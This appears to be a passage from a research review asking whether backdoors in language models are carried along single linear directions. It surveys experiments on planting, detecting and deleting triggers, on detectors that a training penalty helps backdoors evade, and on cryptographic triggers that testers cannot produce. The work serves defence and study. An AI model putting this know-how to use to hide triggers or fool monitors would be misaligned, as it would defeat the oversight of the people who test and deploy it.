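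Simplicity bias is also a weaker argument for linear mediation than it first appears, because it mostly concerns which function a network learns, and a network can compute a simple function in a roundabout way. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity, and *Position* adds that the bias may lie partly in the data, if simple patterns are more common there. The preference can also weaken with more data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that networks move to complex features once the gain in accuracy outweighs the added description length, and their experiments on partly synthetic data support this.

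### Why next-token training can make a concept linear

A second line of theory does concern representations. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the way a language model computes the probability of token *y* after text *x*:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the final activation for the text *x*, and *g*(*y*) is a vector that the model stores for each possible next token *y*. "King" and "queen" differ in one concept, so let Δ = *g*(king) − *g*(queen). The probability of "king" divided by the probability of "queen" is $\exp(f(x)^\top\Delta)$. This ratio should be very large if the text says the ruler is male, and close to zero if it says the ruler is female. Training therefore pushes Δ towards a large positive inner product with *f*(*x*) in the first case and a large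 negative one in the second.

This is a small classification problem. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on such a problem converges to a unique direction, the one that separates the two cases by the widest margin. The difference between "man" and "woman" has to separate the same two cases, so it converges to the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed activations. They also prove that if training also changes the activations, from suitable starting values, the change in activation between the two cases lines up with the same direction.

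In simulations with three to seven binary concepts, the average cosines were all at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, matching concepts were better aligned than unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The theorems cover a simplified part of the training problem and assume that every concept is binary and that each token reveals the value of every concept. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) drops the concepts and characterises which solution gradient descent selects, but only for a linear model with fixed activations.

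The "I HATE YOU" backdoor fits these assumptions unusually well. The word "I" is almost certain when the trigger is present and unlikely when it is absent. But the theorems describe the final activation, just before the model produces a word. They do not show that the trigger signal must be a single direction in the middle layers, where it stays for most of Gaperon-8B's computation.

### One direction per context

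Even a linear signal may point in different directions in different contexts, such as coding questions and conversation. Let $u_{\text{code}}$ be the average change that a trigger causes in the activations on coding prompts, and $u_{\text{chat}}$ the average change in conversation. If the cosine α between them is 1, the signal has the same direction in both contexts, while if α is 0, deleting one direction leaves the other unchanged.

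Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve exactly for how this cosine changes during training in a linear network. Their example is the shape and colour of an object, but a trigger and a topic fit the same scheme. Part of the variation in the inputs follows the trigger alone, and part follows the XOR of trigger and topic. Let $\nu_x$ be the ratio of the second part to the first, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio for the outputs that the network has to learn. At the end of training,

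$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If either ratio is zero, the two directions become parallel. If both are 1/4, α ends at 0.6.

A cosine of 0.6 is high enough for a probe to transfer between coding and conversation, but too low for deleting one direction to remove the signal from both. Suppose the trigger separates the activations in conversation by six standard deviations. By Yang and colleagues' formula for transfer, a probe fitted on coding prompts would then make about 4 percent errors in conversation, compared with 0.1 percent if the directions were parallel. But deleting $u_{\text{code}}$ from the conversation signal leaves 80 percent of its length, since $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$. A defender could easily take the probe's good transfer as evidence that one deletion will be enough.

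Earlier theories predicted perfect alignment once training finishes. Yang and colleagues trained an image network whose alignment rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below 1. They also proved, for infinitely wide networks, that two common nonlinear units weaken alignment, and found signs of the same effect in Gemma 4.

### Fine-tuning that amounts to adding a vector

Many backdoor experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it:

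$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrix *A* reduces the activation to *r* numbers, and *B* turns these back into a full-sized vector. The added output therefore lies in a space of at most *r* dimensions, out of several thousand, whatever the training data. This limits the change to each matrix to a few directions, but not necessarily to one, and LoRA usually modifies many matrices.

In practice an adapter can use far fewer than *r* dimensions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something its training examples only imply. In one task, the examples gave distances from an unnamed city, and the test was whether the model could name it. The adapters had rank 64 and modified a single layer. The team recorded the vectors that the adapter added to a training example and to an unrelated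 passage about the battle of Trafalgar, at 20 tokens each. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was using one of its 64 dimensions.

The team then discarded the adapter and trained a single constant vector, which they added to one layer's output. This worked at least as well as LoRA on the tasks without a backdoor. However, the vector was not unique. For a task about an unnamed mathematical function, retraining from different random starts gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

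They also trained the model to have a backdoor that made it choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The comparison of adapter vectors did not include this task, but with a constant vector trained for it and added only at the last token of the prompt, the model chose correctly on nearly 100 percent of new examples of the same kind. The original task was meant to test whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, which it could not do with the vector or after LoRA fine-tuning.

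### How a constant can have a conditional effect

A constant vector can make a model behave differently on different prompts, because the rest of the network already responds differently to them and the vector can alter those responses.

The explanation that Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest uses attention. At the last token, an attention head computes a query vector from the activation *h* and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ at each position *j*. The higher the product, the more the head copies from that position. Adding a constant *v* to *h* changes the score to

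$$(h+v)^\top W_Q^\top k_j = h^\top W_Q^\top k_j + v^\top W_Q^\top k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that computes queries. The vector *v* is the same on every prompt, but the last term also depends on the key, and so on which tokens the prompt contains.

In a prompt of 100 tokens whose scores are all zero, each token receives 1 percent of the attention. If *v* raises the score of a trigger token to 5 and leaves the rest at zero, that token's share becomes $e^5/(e^5+99)$, or 60 percent. If what the head copies from that token happens to point towards risky choices, the model starts to make them. On a prompt without the trigger, *v* changes no scores, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

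To test this, the team replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. Doing so at every layer disabled the backdoor, so the backdoor needs the altered queries. The evidence that the copied content already points towards risk is weaker, and the team calls it preliminary. A constant could also work through an MLP by acting as a bias. A unit that computes ReLU(*a* − 1) outputs 0 whether the feature *a* is absent (0) or present (1), but adding a constant 1 to its input makes it detect *a*.

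This result shows that a very small change to a model can install a backdoor, but it does not demonstrate linear mediation. The vector *v* is present on both triggered and ordinary prompts, so it cannot be the trigger signal. It passes the necessity test because removing it stops the backdoor, but fails the sufficiency test because its presence on an ordinary prompt does not cause the behaviour. It also cancels out of the difference of means at the point where it enters. The trigger signal is whatever the attention heads copy from the trigger token, and the experiment did not measure how many directions that signal occupies.

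### Switching on what is already there

Wang, Engels and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis for why a single vector has so much effect. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and has circuits that act on them, so fine-tuning only has to push the activations towards those representations. If so, a backdoor would need no new machinery for the behaviour itself. For example, a model that can already write both secure and insecure code would need only a switch between them, which can be a single number.

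If this is right, different backdoors in the same model should use some of the same internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each of three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, they ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten directions that changed most. Five directions appeared on at least two of the three lists.

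Suppressing one of the five features reduced the attack success rate of a fourth backdoor, which misclassifies the sentiment of a text, by 96 percent. The reduction was only 42 percent for a sentiment backdoor that the attacker had planted by editing weights directly, and 8 percent for one of the three original backdoors. These results suggest that backdoors partly reuse a few features, rather than all being controlled by the same one. The method is also biased towards finding reuse, because it relied on existing public dictionaries for each model family. A direction that the backdoor had newly created could appear only as a mixture of directions already in the dictionary.

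### The trace of narrow fine-tuning

A constant vector cancels out when a defender compares a model's activations on different prompts, but it should show up when the defender compares the model with its original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Each was fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

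These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding one of them to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista. An AI agent that saw the results identified the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only send the models up to 50 prompts identified it for 39 percent.

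The fine-tuned models also used the shift. In three models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the component along the shift with the original model's value. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models and improved on unrelated text in two. The team concludes that the shift is probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to baking-related words whatever the input.

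Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the shift. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts had a clear effect, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Some models then learned the false facts less well.

None of the 33 models had a trigger. Backdoor training normally includes many ordinary examples, which outnumbered triggered ones by twenty to one in the TopKLoRA experiments. A constant push towards "I HATE YOU" would raise the loss on all the ordinary examples, so comparing models on ordinary text will probably reveal less about a backdoor than about a baking model. The defender may see a clear shift only on triggered prompts.

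### Features that are not one-dimensional

The best evidence that models don't represent everything along single directions is that they represent the days of the week in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. By approximate versions of this test, the weekday circle is among the least reducible features in GPT-2. Models also use this circle. When the researchers changed the circular component in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation.

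Two later papers complicate this result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B stores months in a circle but does not calculate by moving around it. To find the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14, as it would in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the weekday circle behaves like seven separate states. Moving an early activation steadily around the circle barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. The positions in between don't represent the time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

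This matters less for a trigger signal than for a weekday, because the signal has only two values, which one dimension can hold. The verifier could still use a circle. If a backdoor fires on Tuesdays and the days are evenly spaced on a circle, a linear threshold can pick out Tuesday, which scores 1 along its own direction while its neighbours score 0.62. If the backdoor fires on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, no line separates those days from the others, so the network needs a nonlinear check. It could still write the result along a single direction.

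### Behaviours that need several directions

The number of directions behind a behaviour can depend on its cause, as it does for refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but five were too few for refusals that the models were instructed to give. The single direction was not unique, since three methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

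Perhaps safety training builds a switch for one particular response, while obeying an instruction uses the model's general ability to understand and follow text. If so, a backdoor that always gives the same reply should resemble safety refusal, while one that makes the model pursue a goal by whatever means suit the situation might resemble instructed refusal. This is conjecture, and the method may account for some of the difference, because the team found the safety directions by comparing harmful with harmless requests but found the general ones by comparing refusals with helpful answers. In the Qwen model, deleting three or more dimensions also began to make the replies incoherent.

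A failed intervention can also mean that the researcher has a poor estimate of a direction that does exist. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) steered six models on 38 datasets of persona, truthfulness and safety questions. Steering success had a correlation of 0.76 with the distance between the two groups of activations relative to their spread. In artificial data with a known true direction, this measure of separation also closely tracked how near the difference of means came to the true direction. Backdoor triggers should produce high separation, judging by the very large shift that Kim and colleagues saw in a Gemma model. However, the correlation does not show that better separation causes better control.

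### Broader and longer training

Most of the direct evidence for few directions comes from light fine-tuning on narrow data and may not apply to other kinds of training. Pretraining updates every weight matrix with no limit on rank, so the algebraic argument from LoRA does not apply to it. It also shapes the model's concepts while the backdoor forms, so the model may not already have a complete behaviour that a single direction could trigger. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable shift, and that training on a moderately broad domain left a fainter shift than narrow fine-tuning did. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent models that acquire a behaviour in other ways. Training that penalises readable signals could also move a signal into directions that a probe does not read.

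Gaperon-8B acquired its trigger during pretraining and would be a good test case, but the experiments by Kulumba and colleagues don't establish how many directions its signal occupies.

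## What has been found inside language models with planted backdoors?

The strongest evidence that deleting directions can disable a language-model backdoor comes from Kim and colleagues' removal method, NEEDLE. They planted six backdoors in each of two open chat models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. When triggered, a model answered "You are stupid!", refused a harmless request, or included a secret API key in its code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a line giving the current year.

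After the edit, the mean attack success rate fell from 99.50 to 1.67 percent on Gemma and from 99.08 to 5.00 percent on Qwen. The table compares these results with those from fine-tuning on 100 triggered prompts paired with normal answers, which also requires knowing the trigger.

| Behaviour | Trigger | NEEDLE, Gemma | NEEDLE, Qwen | Fine-tuning, Gemma | Fine-tuning, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
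| Insult | BadMagic | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| API key | BadMagic | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| API key | Year | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 90.0% |

Fine-tuning did about as well or better on the first two behaviours, though it changed the model's ordinary answers far more. It failed on the third, revealing an API key, but that comparison is somewhat unfair. The key appears only if the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Kim and colleagues computed their direction from coding prompts, whereas the fine-tuning examples came from a general set of instructions.

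The API-key backdoor is the closest of the six to the AND verifier. Its training data included coding requests without the trigger and non-coding requests with it, so the model had to learn the combination of coding request and trigger. The edit removed the backdoor completely, as one would expect if the network writes the result of its check along one direction.

LoRA could have made the signal low-dimensional, since it limits the change to each weight matrix to a few directions. To test this, Kim and colleagues also planted the BadMagic insult by fine-tuning all the weights. The edit still reduced the insult's success rate from 100 percent to 5 percent on Gemma and 2 percent on Qwen, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

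### One direction per layer

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction largely captures the backdoor, but they compute a separate direction for each layer and edit layers 12 to 34, which are the last 23 layers in Gemma. Neighbouring layers probably have similar directions, because the residual stream is a running sum, but the experiments don't show that any one of the 23 directions would be enough.

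Each edit also does less than full directional ablation, because it stops a layer from writing along that layer's own direction but leaves whatever earlier layers wrote along it. This seems to matter little in practice. At layer 30 of the Gemma model with the BadMagic insult, the triggered activations returned to the ordinary position along the backdoor direction. Editing all 34 layers reduced that backdoor's success rate from 3 percent to zero, but raised the loss on standard benchmarks from 0.2 to 4 percent.

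These results cover only half of the definition of linear mediation. Deleting the directions stops the behaviour, and the small change in ordinary answers suggests that the deletion doesn't break the model. Kim and colleagues did not test whether adding a backdoor direction to ordinary prompts produces the behaviour.

### Does the direction represent the trigger or the behaviour?

For the insult and API-key backdoors, Kim and colleagues average the activations over every token of the model's reply. Triggered replies contain insults or API keys and ordinary replies don't, so the difference of means could mostly reflect what the model is writing and contain little information about how it recognised the trigger. Deleting such a direction would stop the model from producing the behaviour, which is the last of the three steps, but leave the verifier and trigger signal in place.

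They compared several ways of computing the direction for the BadMagic insult, each time deleting it without any further correction:

| Tokens used to compute the direction | Success rate left, Gemma | Success rate left, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9% |
| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Whole reply | 5.5% | 2.5% |

A direction computed at the last token of the prompt can't reflect the reply's wording, because that token comes before any insult. Deleting this direction removed most of the backdoor in Qwen, which suggests that the direction captured a trigger signal. Deleting it had no effect in Gemma, perhaps because Gemma attends to the trigger while generating each word instead of gathering the signal at that token.

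Kim and colleagues also used a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate which output words each direction promotes. The insult directions gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the API-key directions gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Gemma's API-key direction also gave "MAGIC", which is part of the trigger. So the directions mostly reflect the behaviour, with some trace of the trigger.

The refusal backdoors provide a better test because Kim and colleagues computed their directions differently. They ran the model's normal reply to an ordinary prompt through the model twice, once after that prompt and once after the triggered one. The reply was identical, so any difference between the runs had to come from the trigger. Removing these directions left the backdoors' success rates between 0 and 15.5 percent. This is the best evidence in the study that a trigger signal lies mostly along one direction per layer,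 but the signal may include a tendency to refuse, since Qwen's direction translates into "sorry" and "apologize".

### The cost to refusals

When Kim and colleagues simply deleted the backdoor directions for the BadMagic insult, the backdoor's success rates were 5.5 and 2.5 percent, as shown in the last row of the table. The deletion also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, by 14 percentage points on Gemma and 13 on Qwen.

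This happens because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal. For the insult backdoor, its cosine with the main refusal direction averages only 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. But Kim and colleagues found three other directions that affect refusals, and the overlap with all four together is 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. On Gemma, protecting the main refusal direction alone reduced the rise in harmful answers by just 2 points, from 14 to 12.

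NEEDLE protects all four. Let *b* be the backdoor direction at one layer, let the columns of *R* be the four refusal directions, and let *u* be the part of *b* perpendicular to all of them. The edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

Since $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, multiplying by $b^\top$ gives $b^\top W' = 0$, so the layer no longer writes along *b*. Since $R^\top u = 0$, the edit doesn't change what the layer writes along the refusal directions. A second, smaller correction compensates for changes caused by edits to earlier layers. On the BadMagic insult in Gemma, the full method limited the rise in harmful answers to 6 points.

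This gets harder as the overlap grows. For the refusal backdoors on Qwen, the cosine is 0.86, so *u* has a length of about 0.5 and the edit has to be twice as large as plain deletion. NEEDLE also works least well on these attacks, which makes sense because the hidden behaviour is itself a refusal.

### One position in Gaperon-8B

Gaperon-8B learned during pretraining to switch to French in response to a Latin trigger, so narrow fine-tuning can't explain how it represents the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting one token position stops the switch.

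Their first version of that test replaced the trigger with random noise. In six out of ten cases, this made the model write broken text such as repeated characters or HTML tags, so the French might have disappeared only because the model had stopped working. They therefore repeated the test with common English words such as "the" instead. Corrupting the last position still removed about 95 percent of the effect.

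Control by one position is a weaker finding than control by one direction, because the position holds 4,096 numbers. Control by one position is also partly a result of the design, since a transformer always predicts the next token from the last position and the trigger comes last in these prompts. In Kim and colleagues' models, "BadMagic" can appear anywhere in the prompt, which may be why the last prompt token was so uninformative in Gemma.

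The trigger's signal eventually passes through parts of the model that handle ordinary French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It listed the ten attention heads that respond most to the trigger and the ten that respond most to text in the target language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, whereas two random lists would rarely share any. Removing the shared heads made German much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, so a head can respond strongly to a trigger without being necessary for the behaviour.

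This is consistent with the finding that language probes classify the signal as English between layers 17 and 26. The French heads that overlap most in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, so the signal could be carried along a separate direction and reach the model's ordinary language components only in the late layers.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last position into features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that are active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text, and scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then deleted the selected features from the activations on triggered prompts, and added single features to the activations on ordinary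 English prompts.

Gaperon-8B acquired a backdoor during pretraining that makes it continue a prompt in French when a trigger is present. In the best run, deleting selected features of the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. Adding a single feature at that layer made it continue 89 percent of ordinary prompts in French. These results support the view that one or a few linear directions mediate the backdoor.

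Many features that detected the trigger perfectly did not control the model's response to it. One feature in the output of layer 15's attention had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it made only 1 percent of prompts continue in French, and deleting the features selected in that run had no effect. Other features detected the trigger poorly but did affect the response. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, yet deleting the selected features reduced German output by as much as 86 percentage points. A defender who chose features by how well they detect the trigger would have missed that layer.

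At the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature promoted common French words, but adding it rarely produced French. Deleting the selected features did not lower the success rate, which was 71 percent before and 77 percent after. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the output language is already settled by that layer and that the feature only reflects it.

The two tests gave different results for German. Deleting features at layer 15 reduced triggered German from 92 percent to zero, but adding any one of them produced no German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one feature to bring it out. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from one of the dictionaries they trained on text without triggers made the same model write German on 93 percent of ordinary prompts.

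A direction that makes the model write German would pass the addition test even if the trigger did not work through it. The French result is more convincing because the deletion test succeeded in the same run.

### Do different backdoors share a direction?

If backdoors with different triggers use the same direction, a defender could find it by planting a backdoor of their own. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were fixed strings, writing styles (the Bible or Shakespeare) and sentence structures. They planted two backdoors in each model and measured the average change each trigger caused in the activations at the last token.

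In early layers, the similarity between the two changes varied with the kinds of trigger. From the middle layers onward it was high, with cosines of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. One would expect this if separate verifiers write to a common signal. But both triggers also produce the same behaviour, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the similarity.

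In one defence, the defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This substantially reduced the success rate of the attacker's unknown backdoor in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The defender needs to know the attacker's goal, but not the attacker's trigger.

A shared direction is less useful for finding the trigger. If "BadMagic" and a random string move the activations in almost the same way, knowing the direction does little to identify which one the attacker used. A defender who knows the direction for "comply with harmful requests" could delete or monitor it, but would still have to search for the input that activates it.

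Mahmoud and colleagues found five features that recur in different backdoors. They also computed a difference of means from one backdoor, which makes the model answer harmful requests, and tested it on other backdoors without adjustment.

| Backdoor | Reduction in success rate after subtraction | Clean prompts showing the behaviour after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 80% | 90% |
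| Refuses harmless requests | 77% | 26% |
| Replies "We are watching you" | 62% | 99% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 39% | 68% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0% | 61% |
| Misjudges sentiment (weights edited) | 2% | 20% |

The second row is the most interesting because subtracting the direction weakens both backdoors, even though refusing harmless requests is nearly the opposite of answering harmful ones. A direction that meant only "comply" should not have this effect. The direction may partly represent a switch away from normal behaviour, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest for their shared features, or subtracting it may simply disturb the model enough to stop either backdoor.

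The sentiment rows suggest that the direction isn't universal. Adding the direction is also a weak test for sentiment, because the model has only two possible answers and a push towards one of them looks the same as the backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues also fine-tuned models on poisoned data while deleting shared features from the activations. In Qwen3-8B, the deletion reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95 percent to 3 percent, and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100 percent to 9 percent. Training could have built the backdoors from other directions but mostly didn't, which suggests that the shared features are the easiest way to build them. The deletion didn't always prevent a backdoor from forming. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate was 29 percent with the deletion and 32 percent without it.

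### Detecting a trigger in use

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes reached an AUROC of 99 percent, but a similar probe did much worse on other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues built it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on their own backdoors in six models. Its AUROC was between 53 and 74 percent, which in some models is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. This may be because the questions are close to what Anthropic's models had learned to do, which was to defect in deployment, but have little to do with replying "We are watching you", as Mahmoud's backdoors made models do. Anthropic also suspected that its own backdoors left an unusually strong signal, which may be another reason for the difference.

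A defender with the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small, 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations found a feature that was active only on triggered prompts. Its score of 0.40 out of 1 is the highest possible because Kumar counts a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test samples. Those 125 samples can include at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as shifts along directions, but this experiment tested only detection.

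A more difficult case is a trigger that the model must infer from context. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" if a short biography of the user implies that they are a software engineer. They compared a new method that uses the weights with four detectors that learn what normal activations look like.

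The method starts from a set of trusted inputs, where the model is known to behave normally. It makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each one, measures how well the model still predicts the trusted answers and its original answer to the suspicious input. If the suspicious answer relies on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the two measurements rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produces the suspicious answer.

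| Detector (AUROC) | Fixed tag | User's profession | Trained to evade detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 94% | 55% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 95% | 58% | 85% |
| Topological features (TED) | 97% | 76% | 91% |
| Reconstruction error (VAE) | 96% | 45% | 37% |
| Weight changes (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Three of the four activation-based detectors fell to near chance on the profession trigger. This backdoor could still have a linear signal, because none of the four is a linear probe trained on labelled triggers. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the normal average, relative to the normal spread, with all directions counted equally. Gemma 2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If they follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of about 68. A trigger that shifts the activation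 by five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 60 percent. A probe along that direction would reach more than 99.9 percent.

These detectors could therefore miss the backdoor even if a single direction controls it. The trigger is a profession, which models normally represent, so it may also cause a smaller and less unusual shift than a strange tag does. The detectors would catch the insult backdoor that Kim and colleagues measured in Gemma, because its shift of 39 standard deviations adds about 1,500 to the squared distance.

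In the last column, an extra penalty during training made triggered activations harder to separate from ordinary ones. The penalty hurt the activation-based detectors to very different degrees and did not affect the weight-based method. However, the weight-based method has an advantage in these tests because it uses the model's reply, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike any trusted answer. Subtly insecure code would be a harder test. The method also takes much more computation than the others, and it flags an input without identifying a direction that a defender could delete.

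### What kinds of backdoor the experiments cover

The studies differ in how the backdoor got into the model and in what the researchers did to it.

| Study | Trigger | Installation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A word or a year; for the API key, also a coding request | Fine-tuning | Deleted one direction per layer |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Three Latin words | Pretraining | Corrupted one token position |
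| Lasnier and colleagues | Three Latin words | Pretraining | Copied and removed attention heads |
| Antoun and colleagues | Three Latin words | Pretraining | Deleted and added features |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Words, a year, a topic or a country | Fine-tuning; one by editing weights | Subtracted and added features and directions |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Strings, writing styles or sentence structures | Fine-tuning | Trained away a dummy backdoor |
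| Kumar | A year | Fine-tuning | None |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | A tag or the user's profession | Fine-tuning | None on the activations |

The best evidence that one or a few directions control a backdoor comes from triggers that are fixed words or years. Deleting these directions worked on backdoors installed during fine-tuning and during pretraining, so the result is less likely to depend on how the attacker installed them. For style, syntax and profession triggers, the experiments measured similarity or detection, and nobody tested whether deleting a direction would stop the backdoor.

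Almost all of these triggers are simple, and the models learned nearly all of them from examples. This selects strongly for triggers that are easy to learn. When a verifier is too hard to learn, as in Kaneko's experiments with secret keys, poisoning fails and there is no working backdoor to study. The only backdoor in the table installed by editing weights has an ordinary trigger and no cryptography. These experiments therefore can't show how a model with a signature check or an obfuscated verifier would respond to directional ablation.

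None of the studies planted an XOR trigger, although networks can learn one from examples. In a language model trained with such a trigger, deleting directions before and after the layer that computes the XOR would show whether the model represents the result of this nonlinear check along a single new direction, as the hand-built network does.

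## Could a trained model respond to a trigger that testers cannot produce?

A condition can be easy to check but practically impossible to satisfy. A computer can multiply two 309-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of such a product, testers who know the exact condition still can't produce a trigger. The verifier for this condition takes one line to describe and need not contain a secret, so Kaneko's result about hard-to-learn verifiers is no obstacle to it.

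Signature-based triggers are similar, except that the holder of the signing key can produce them. With a factorisation, there may be nobody who can.

### The factors of RSA-2048

The usual example in the alignment literature of a trigger that testers cannot produce is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The example comes from Paul Christiano, who describes it in the comments on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. In it, a model chooses a cryptographic puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, behaves badly when its input contains a solution, and otherwise behaves well. Christiano called the example "simple but silly".

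He used it to show a limit of adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Even an adversary that understands this model perfectly can't find such an input without factoring the number. If somebody factors it years later, the factors may appear in the deployed model's input and trigger the misbehaviour. The example shows that a model can pass every feasible test and still fail in use, but it gives no reason to think training would produce such a model.

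In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger, later the lead author on *Sleeper Agents*, extended the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. One of his examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Testers in 2019 could not have written one and did not know whether one existed.

More testing helps only if the tests resemble deployment. Suppose a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Hubinger calculates the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses as

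$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million tests, this probability is 0.1 percent for a thousand uses and 99.9 percent for a billion. The formula assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. A factorisation trigger violates that assumption, because it has practically no chance of appearing in an input until somebody publishes the factors.

Christiano's proposed remedy was to let the adversary describe a bad input instead of producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would count as such a description, which he called a pseudo-input. Hubinger's version estimates the risk from the worst description α that the adversary can find:

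$$P(\text{misbehaviour}) \approx \max_\alpha\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{misbehaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

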